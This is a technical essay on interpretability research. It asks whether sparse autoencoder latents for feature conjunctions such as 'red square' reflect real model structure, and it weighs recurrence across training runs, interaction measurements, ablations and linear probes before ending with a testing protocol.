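Recurrence has no such value if the runs began with the same latents. This is the point at issue in a dispute over *archetypal SAEs*. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) grouped an image model's activations into clusters and required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, allowing a small deviation. When the image model was DINOv2, matched directions from different runs had an average cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs, and reconstruction was almost as good.

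However, every run started with its decoder directions at the same cluster centres, and only the initial encoder weights and the data order differed. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish *stability*, agreement at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilization shows that the data constrain what an SAE learns.

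They tested the explanation by giving ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared start. The table shows the average distance between matched decoder directions (one minus their cosine), so lower values mean better agreement:

| SAE | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

When the SAEs shared a starting point, ordinary ones agreed more closely than archetypal ones, so the agreement did not require the archetypal constraint, which may have reduced it.

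These experiments covered only pictures of rabbits in one image model and one layer of Pythia-160M, with a single group of settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. The criticism also doesn't affect the method's other results. For example, Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects and checked whether single latents could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were 94% to 96% accurate, and standard designs about 80% to 83%. But the published agreement between runs is poor evidence that archetypal SAEs find the same latents independently.

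A shared start of this kind is especially misleading for conjunctions. If we grouped the activations of the nine coloured shapes into nine clusters, the centres would be the nine sums. Every run would then start with a complete set of conjunction latents, and agreement at the end would show only that training had not removed them.

### Which recurrences count for more

A recurrence tells us more if the change between runs would probably have removed an artifact but kept a genuine conjunction. By this standard, a new seed is the weakest of the usual changes and a design with different incentives is the strongest:

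| What changes | What recurrence makes less likely | What can still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of the starting weights | Any incentive in the objective |
| Dictionary size | A blend due to too few latents | Sparsity, which favours conjunctions at larger sizes too |
| Sparsity level | A merger that pays only when few latents may fire | Parts so regular that merging them always pays |
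| Design, if its incentives differ | A merger that pays only by reducing the number of active latents | A combination that is common in the data but that the model never uses as a unit |

Recurrence in a larger dictionary helps rule out blends, but not the nine conjunctions of coloured shapes, which are still the best solution with twenty latents if only one can be active at a time.

*Beyond SAEs* also gives an example in which recurrence across sizes depends on the dictionary's design. In the vision model CLIP, ReLU and TopK SAEs each had a latent for golden retrievers, and versions four times as large had nearly the same latent, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. The paper's own method agrees better across seeds, but its larger dictionary replaced the single latent with six for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes, with cosines to the original between 0.65 and 0.75. The larger dictionaries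 also had more active latents, so size may not be the only cause. Neither the single latent nor the group of six is clearly the unit that the model uses, although each would count as a recurring result by some standard.

Changing the sparsity level more directly affects the incentive to learn conjunctions. If two latents can be active instead of one, parts and conjunctions reconstruct the nine coloured shapes equally well, so the objective no longer requires conjunctions. With an L1 penalty, merging parts of fixed strength into one latent lowers the loss at every penalty weight. But if the parts' strengths vary independently, merging lowers the loss only when the penalty weight is high, so reducing the weight should remove the conjunction.

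The toy experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give another reason to vary L0, since setting it too low made SAEs lose the correct features even when training started from them. Recurrence at several L0 values, including some high ones, should therefore count for more than recurrence in the same number of new seeds. A failure to recur at high L0 is harder to interpret, because SAEs agree less between seeds when more latents can fire.

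Recurrence across architectures is stronger evidence than recurrence across seeds only if the architectures differ in how strongly they encourage merging features. TopK and BatchTopK encourage it almost equally, so finding a latent in both is little better evidence than finding it under two seeds. HierarchicalTopK probably favours conjunctions even more than TopK does, because its strongest latents must reconstruct the input without help from the weaker ones.

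Suppose instead that a new design favours only one in five of the artifacts that the old one favoured. Suppose also that genuine conjunctions and the artifacts it favours each have an 80% chance of appearing in the new design, while other artifacts have a 10% chance. An artifact then appears with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$. Finding the latent multiplies the odds that it is genuine by $0.8/0.24 \approx 3.3$, which is twice the largest factor that any number of new seeds could give in the earlier example. Failing to find it divides the odds by 3.8.

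Varying the SAE design can't fully answer the giraffe objection, because all the designs are trained on the same activations and none of their objectives depends on how later layers use those activations.

### Matryoshka SAEs and two traps

This kind of test needs a change of incentive, which Matryoshka SAEs can provide. If the latents for "red" and "square" are in an early prefix, the Matryoshka loss penalises a late "red square" latent that replaces them. A conjunction latent that appears both in ordinary SAEs and in the last group of a Matryoshka SAE has therefore arisen under quite different incentives.

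A known artifact can still affect this comparison. An early prefix with too few latents can blend correlated colours and shapes, and later latents may then specialise in correcting the blend for one combination. Since the blend depends on the number of latents in the first prefix, researchers should vary the prefix sizes between runs as well as the seed. A latent for a genuine interaction should persist when the prefix sizes change, while one that corrects a particular blend should change or disappear.

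But Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee recurrence. Martin-Linares and Ling note that latents in a Matryoshka SAE can still be composed, and that different runs or sparsity levels may not use the same ones. *Beyond SAEs* compared the overall structure of dictionaries by clustering the latents of several CLIP runs. At the largest dictionary size, the correlation between cluster sizes in different runs was 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.95 for the paper's own method. If Matryoshka runs differ this much in general, failing to find a conjunction in a second run is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

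The nested prefixes also create false recurrence. The Gemma-2-2B dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues trained has five prefixes, and the smallest contains 2,048 latents that all five share. If someone treated the prefixes as five dictionaries, each of these latents would seem to recur at every size with a cosine of 1, even one with a random direction. A real test across sizes needs separately trained SAEs. The same problem arises with the core latents of Martin-Linares and Ling, who copied the encoder vectors from one SAE to the next and froze them.

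The opposite error is to miss a genuine recurrence. An ordinary "red square" latent tends to include both parts and the interaction component $r$, while a late Matryoshka latent may hold $r$ alone. With parts of length 1, their cosine is $|r|/\sqrt{2 + |r|^2}$. Even when the interaction is as long as either part, this is only 0.577, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The pair also fails a comparison of what each latent adds to the reconstruction, because the late latent leaves out both parts. At that length, the parts make up two thirds of the squared length of the ordinary latent's contribution, while Li's limit is a quarter. Both latents still fire on red squares and nothing else, so comparing when they fire would reveal the recurrence.

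We could also remove the "red" and "square" directions from both latents before comparing them. If the conjunction is genuine, $r$ is left in both and the cosine is close to 1. If the ordinary latent is a pure conjunction, only training noise is left. This test requires good estimates of the "red" and "square" directions, because an error in them could leave the same remainder in both latents and look like an interaction.

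A high cosine before this step can therefore be a bad sign. If a late Matryoshka latent points almost the same way as the ordinary "red square" latent, it also contains the parts, "red" and "square". Unless an early prefix failed to learn those parts, the late latent is probably replacing their separate latents, which Matryoshka training should discourage. A cosine of about 0.58 between two latents that fire on the same inputs would be a better sign.

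### When a conjunction does not recur

If a genuine conjunction fails to appear in 5% of new runs and an artifact in 39%, as in the first calculation, a single failure divides the odds that a conjunction is genuine by 7.8. But genuine conjunctions probably recur in fewer than 95% of runs, which would make a failure weaker evidence against them.

According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary considerably, and often fewer than half of a dictionary's latents recur when the seed changes. Conjunction latents may be among the less stable ones, because a conjunction is never more common than its parts and its latent has to respond to a particular combination. If genuine conjunctions recurred in only 61% of runs, the same as the average for artifacts, one failure to recur would not be evidence either way. If they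 recurred even less often, a failure would be slight evidence that the conjunction is genuine.

Repeated failures to recur are no more independent than repeated successes. Suppose that 30% of genuine conjunctions are too rare for the chosen dictionary size and recur in only 10% of runs, while the others recur in 95%. Ten failures in ten runs then multiply the odds that a conjunction is genuine by only about 0.75. The latent is probably either an accident of one run or a genuine conjunction too rare for this dictionary size, and more seeds won't distinguish the two.

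A genuine conjunction can also fail to recur because training was too short, or because different runs use different directions within the same subspace. To interpret the failure, we can check how well the SAEs without the latent reconstruct the inputs it fired on. If they use only "red" and "square" latents for red squares and reconstruct them as well as other coloured shapes, those two latents are probably enough, and the failure counts against an interaction. If they all make the same error on red squares, they may be missing an interaction component.

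## Which tests on the model itself can add what recurrence leaves out?

Even perfect recurrence doesn't show whether the model's activations contain more than the sum of the conjunction's parts, or whether later layers use any extra component. We can test both directly on the model, and the basic test doesn't need an SAE.

### Four activations and one subtraction

Take the model's activation at the same layer and position for the phrases "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle". Average each over many sentences, then compute

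$$D = \bar{x}_{\text{red square}} - \bar{x}_{\text{red circle}} - \bar{x}_{\text{blue square}} + \bar{x}_{\text{blue circle}}$$

Each colour and each shape appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if the model only adds colour to shape, everything cancels. Suppose the activation has three entries. Red contributes 3 to the first entry and blue contributes 1, while square contributes 2 to the second and circle contributes 1:

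| | Addition only | Something extra on red squares |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0.5) |
| Red circle | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| *D* | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

*D* alone doesn't show which phrase is unusual. Putting the extra 0.5 on blue circles gives the same *D*, and so does taking 0.5 away from red circles. Adding a third colour and a third shape helps, because *D* can then be computed for nine choices of two colours and two shapes. If only red squares have something extra, *D* is non-zero for exactly the four choices that include red squares.

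### How much interaction is ordinary

In a real model, *D* is almost never exactly zero, partly because layer normalisation rescales the input to each attention or feed-forward block. If we rescale the four additive vectors in the table to length one, *D* becomes (0.14, 0.05, 0), even though the example adds nothing specific to red squares.

Context has a similar effect. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention, so the amount that goes to "red" depends on the other words. Phrases can also have meanings of their own. Red Square is a place in Moscow, and a model that has learned this may show an interaction that has nothing to do with shapes.

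We therefore need to know how large *D* is for pairs that there is no reason to combine, such as a colour and a weekday in the same sentence. *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) shows how much this depends on the pair. Shu gave three small language models statements such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two. Shu then divided the squared length of the interaction by the sum of the squared lengths of the interaction and the two separate effects. Pure noise would give about a third, because four averages can differ in three independent ways, one of which is the interaction.

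The interaction's share was 0.09% in GPT-2, 1.08% in Qwen2.5 and 0.45% in Llama 3.2 when the two attributes were a colour and a shape. It was 41% to 59% when they were of the same kind, such as the colours of both people. The same-kind interaction distinguishes matching colours from differing ones, and it depends heavily on repeated words. In a separate comparison, using different words for the two attributes lowered the share from 48% to 6% in Qwen and from 56% to 8% in Llama. Baseline pairs should therefore match the candidate in word overlap, as well as in word frequency and distance.

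The low share for colour and shape suggests that these models mostly add the two. But Shu measured it in the output of one attention layer, at a position in the question, so the result could differ at the words "red square".

### Removing the interaction and keeping the parts

An interaction well above the baseline could still have no effect on the output. To test this, we can subtract *D* from the activation on red squares and let the rest of the model run. On average, this replaces the activation with the one that addition predicts from the other three phrases:

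$$\bar{x}_{\text{red square}} - D = \bar{x}_{\text{red circle}} + \bar{x}_{\text{blue square}} - \bar{x}_{\text{blue circle}}$$

In the example, (3, 2, 0.5) becomes (3, 2, 0), which leaves colour and shape intact. We could also add *D* to the activation on a blue circle and see whether the output moves towards whatever is specific to red squares.

Ablating a whole "red square" latent is a much cruder test. If the "red" and "square" parts each have length 1 and the interaction component has length 0.5, the interaction makes up only a ninth of the squared length of what the latent contributes. Removing the other eight ninths will probably change the model's behavior whether or not the model uses the interaction, just as removing the "short" latent affected spelling only through "starts with S".

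If only red squares have an extra component, the two-way decomposition into $\mu$, $c_i$, $s_j$ and $r_{ij}$ assigns part of it to the averages for red, for square and for all phrases. With two colours and two shapes, $r_{ij}$ for red squares contains a quarter of the extra component, and with three of each it contains four ninths. Subtracting $r_{ij}$ from red squares alone would therefore leave most of the component in place in both cases.

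*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to calendar months. A typical prompt says that a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is as long as from May 13 to some other date. The model has to infer a gap of two months and answer "July". The researchers varied the three months independently, giving 1,728 combinations, and split the activation at the last word into a separate contribution from each month, interactions between pairs of months and an interaction among all three.

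In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the interaction between the first two months did the most damage around layers 15 to 17. In later layers, the model depended on the three-way interaction. From about layer 18, keeping only this interaction and the overall average gave better answers than the unmodified model did. Arora and colleagues reproduced the results on six other models.

The other two pairs of months also had interactions clearly organised by the gap between the months, but removing them hardly changed the answers. Control experiments suggested that this structure can arise just because the months appear together in the prompt. So an interaction can be well organised but have little effect on the task.

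Two features of the experiment are worth copying. Arora and colleagues edited one layer at a time, so later layers could use earlier words to recompute what was missing, and they measured this recovery by also running the model with only the overall average in place. They also took the interaction for the first two months from prompts about hours and put it into prompts about months, which restored most of the lost accuracy. A quirk of one prompt would be unlikely to transfer like this.

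Shu also removed an interaction and replaced it with one estimated from sentences with other names. In all three models, this brought the output closer to its original value than a random or reversed vector of the same length did. The advantage over a random vector was tiny, at most 0.009 in log-odds. In Qwen, adding the same interaction vector raised the margin for the right answer on one set of prompts and lowered it on another, so an average over varied prompts could hide a real effect.

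The calendar task requires combining months, but most sentences about red squares don't require the model to combine "red" with "square". An instruction such as "press the button only for red squares" would require it, but might also lead the model to build a conjunction it doesn't otherwise have. So if the claim is about how the model normally represents red squares, both *D* and its effects should come from ordinary sentences.

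### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

The adjective test by Bolik and colleagues examined latents instead of interaction components. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on a noun alone no longer fired on it when it had one or more adjectives. This share grew with the number of adjectives, and often with depth.

They then applied the same SAE to earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% had been, mostly on the noun itself. At the layer where these latents were lost, around 80% had an encoder value near zero on the noun before the activation function, so there was little sign of strong suppression. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the model still uses much of what is lost at one layer, though this can't explain every lost latent, and that active latents don't behave like a collection of separate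 properties.

We would expect a near-zero value if a conjunction latent had replaced the property's own latent. In the earlier example with "red", "square" and "red square" latents, the SAE's encoder computes red minus square for the "red" latent, which is zero when a red square has both properties at equal strength. But we would also see a near-zero value if the model no longer represented that property at that layer. Matryoshka SAEs lost latents in a similar way, which Bolik and colleagues take as evidence against absorption as the main cause. TopK SAEs can't keep all of a noun's latents active and also activate new ones, because the number of active latents is fixed.

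Adding an adjective also changes the noun's position and the word before it. A latent for nouns that directly follow "a" would switch off in "a yellow shovel" even if it did not represent a conjunction. Comparing "yellow shovel", "yellow bucket", "rusty shovel" and "rusty bucket" would avoid this problem, since every phrase has one adjective. If *D* were no larger than for unrelated pairs but the active latents still depended on the combination, the SAE would more likely be the source of the instability.

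### When the effects of latents do not add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) asked whether we can predict the joint effect of several latents from their separate effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed the contributions of different subsets while keeping the rest of the activation fixed. They measured an output such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They tested 384 subsets per prompt, using 256 to fit a prediction and 128 to check it.

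Across three models and six behaviours, a prediction with one number per latent ranked the held-out subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9782. Adding a number for each of the 120 pairs of latents raised the average to 0.9959 and improved the ranking in all 18 settings. The same number of randomly chosen three-way terms helped less.

Combining steering directions was much less predictable. With 16 published directions added to Llama-3.1 8B on a set of difficult exam questions, the correlation was 0.5874 without pair terms and 0.7790 with them, which still left 39% of the variation unexplained.

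A pair term for "red" and "square" is based on the same four-way difference as *D*, but applied to the output *g*:

$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{red only}) - g(\text{square only}) + g(\text{neither})$$

It can be non-zero even if the layer itself is purely additive, for example when a later neuron computes ReLU(red + square − 1). The study is therefore good evidence that later computation combines latents, but it doesn't show that the combination is already present where the SAE reads the activation.

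The experiment could also miss an interaction component that is present there. If the SAE failed to capture the component, it would be in the reconstruction error, which Ma and colleagues left unchanged. If a "red square" latent captured the component, the experiment would remove it along with red and square.

They also compared latents with random rotations, which mix the 16 contributions while preserving their sum. The latents' effects were closer to additive in every setting. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, summing the separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained for latents and 12% for rotations. This suggests that SAE latents are better units than arbitrary directions. Comparing a dictionary of parts with a dictionary of conjunctions would be better evidence of which the model uses.

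### Combinations that can be read but may not be used

A common way to look for a property in a model is to train a *linear probe*, which compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. A probe that detects red squares isn't evidence of an interaction between red and square, because if each contributes 1 to the sum, the probe can detect red squares by checking whether the total is above 1.5.

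XOR, which is true when exactly one of two properties is present, is harder to detect. If activations are purely additive, the probe's scores for "red square" and "blue circle" add up to the same total as its scores for "red circle" and "blue square", so it can't put the last two above the threshold and the first two below it. It can classify at most three of the four correctly, or 75%. A perfect XOR probe on these four averages would mean that *D* is not zero.

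In 2024, the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reported that probes for XORs of two features worked almost perfectly in LLaMA-2-13B. The test statements gave the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". One probe detected whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no obvious use. With the model's weights shuffled, this probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%, so the result seems to depend on training.

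The evidence is less clear for arbitrary pairs. A commenter who tried product reviews on another model got at most 75%. The XOR direction also accounted for little of the variation in the original experiment. "Not" was visible in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

Another commenter suggested that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present, because attention heads compete and neurons saturate. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a more specific explanation from a toy network. It had 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time, and was trained to compute AND for every pair. For any two inputs, its neurons fell into four types, with roughly these activations:

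| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 6.67(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second-to-last column gives AND, which was the training target. Newgas points out that other weights give any other logical function of the two inputs. The last column gives XOR, which was not a training target, so a probe could find a combination that is only a by-product of computing something else. The XOR weights are larger, up to 13.3 compared with 4, so XOR should be more sensitive to noise.

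Information that looks useful can be readable in a model without giving much control over its output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found directions for categories such as places in Asia. For research topics, across four models, these directions identified an item's category correctly 53% to 69% of the time, but swapping one category's direction for another's changed the model's answer to match only 12% to 19% of the time. The swap may have been a poor intervention, so the low rate doesn't prove that the models don't use the information.

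An intervention should use *D*, which estimates what the combination adds to the activation, because a probe's weights may not be the right vector to remove. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that a feature adds to the activation from the vector that reads it. The two can point in different directions because the reading vector has to avoid interference from other features. The paper also shows that storing features so that linear probes can read them all takes more neurons than storing them for non-linear readout. Later layers are non-linear, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that they can't use a combination.

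### A protocol for one candidate

Suppose an SAE has a "red square" latent and we want to know whether it is a genuine conjunction. The following tests combine recurrence with tests on the model:

| Step | Result for | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrain with three seeds, at a higher L0, and as Matryoshka SAEs with different prefix sizes | Latents that fire on red squares persist in all of these | They disappear, and "red" and "square" reconstruct red squares as well as other coloured shapes |
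| 2. Compute *D* for three colours and three shapes, and for 100 unrelated pairs | *D* is larger than for nearly all unrelated pairs, mainly when red squares are included | *D* is within the usual range for unrelated pairs |
| 3. Remove the "red" and "square" directions from the latent's decoder direction and from *D*, then compare the remainders | The remainders point the same way in every run | The latent's remainder is mostly noise, or points elsewhere |
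| 4. Subtract *D* from the activation on red squares | Behaviour specific to red squares weakens, while answers about colour and shape stay the same | The change is no larger than with other vectors of the same length |
| 5. Put back a *D* estimated from different sentences | The behaviour returns | It returns no more than with a random vector |

Three seeds are enough for the first step because further recurrences under the same objective add almost nothing. Matching should rely on when latents fire, since a Matryoshka latent may hold only the interaction component. In the second step, if 95 of the 100 unrelated pairs have an interaction share below 2%, a share of 6% for red squares would count as evidence for the conjunction. A share of 1.5% would count against it, even if there were enough sentences to show that the share isn't zero. Half of the sentences should be held out to check that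 *D* has the same direction in both halves.

The fourth step needs an output that depends on the combination, such as a next word whose log-odds have their own four-way difference. Suppose this difference is 1.2. If subtracting *D* lowers it to 0.3, while subtracting random vectors or the *D* of unrelated pairs leaves it above 1.0, the model uses the interaction. If subtracting *D* lowers it only to 1.1, the rest of the model probably computes the combination from red and square. Before accepting that conclusion, we should repeat the edit at neighbouring layers and at all positions that carry the phrase, because later layers can restore what a single edit removes.

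The second step takes the least work and could come first. If a candidate latent fails it at the SAE's layer, the latent is probably not a genuine conjunction there, however often it recurs. If the candidate passes but fails the fourth step at every layer, the interaction is more like the unused ones between months. If it passes both but fails the first step, the model uses the conjunction but SAEs don't reliably give it a latent.
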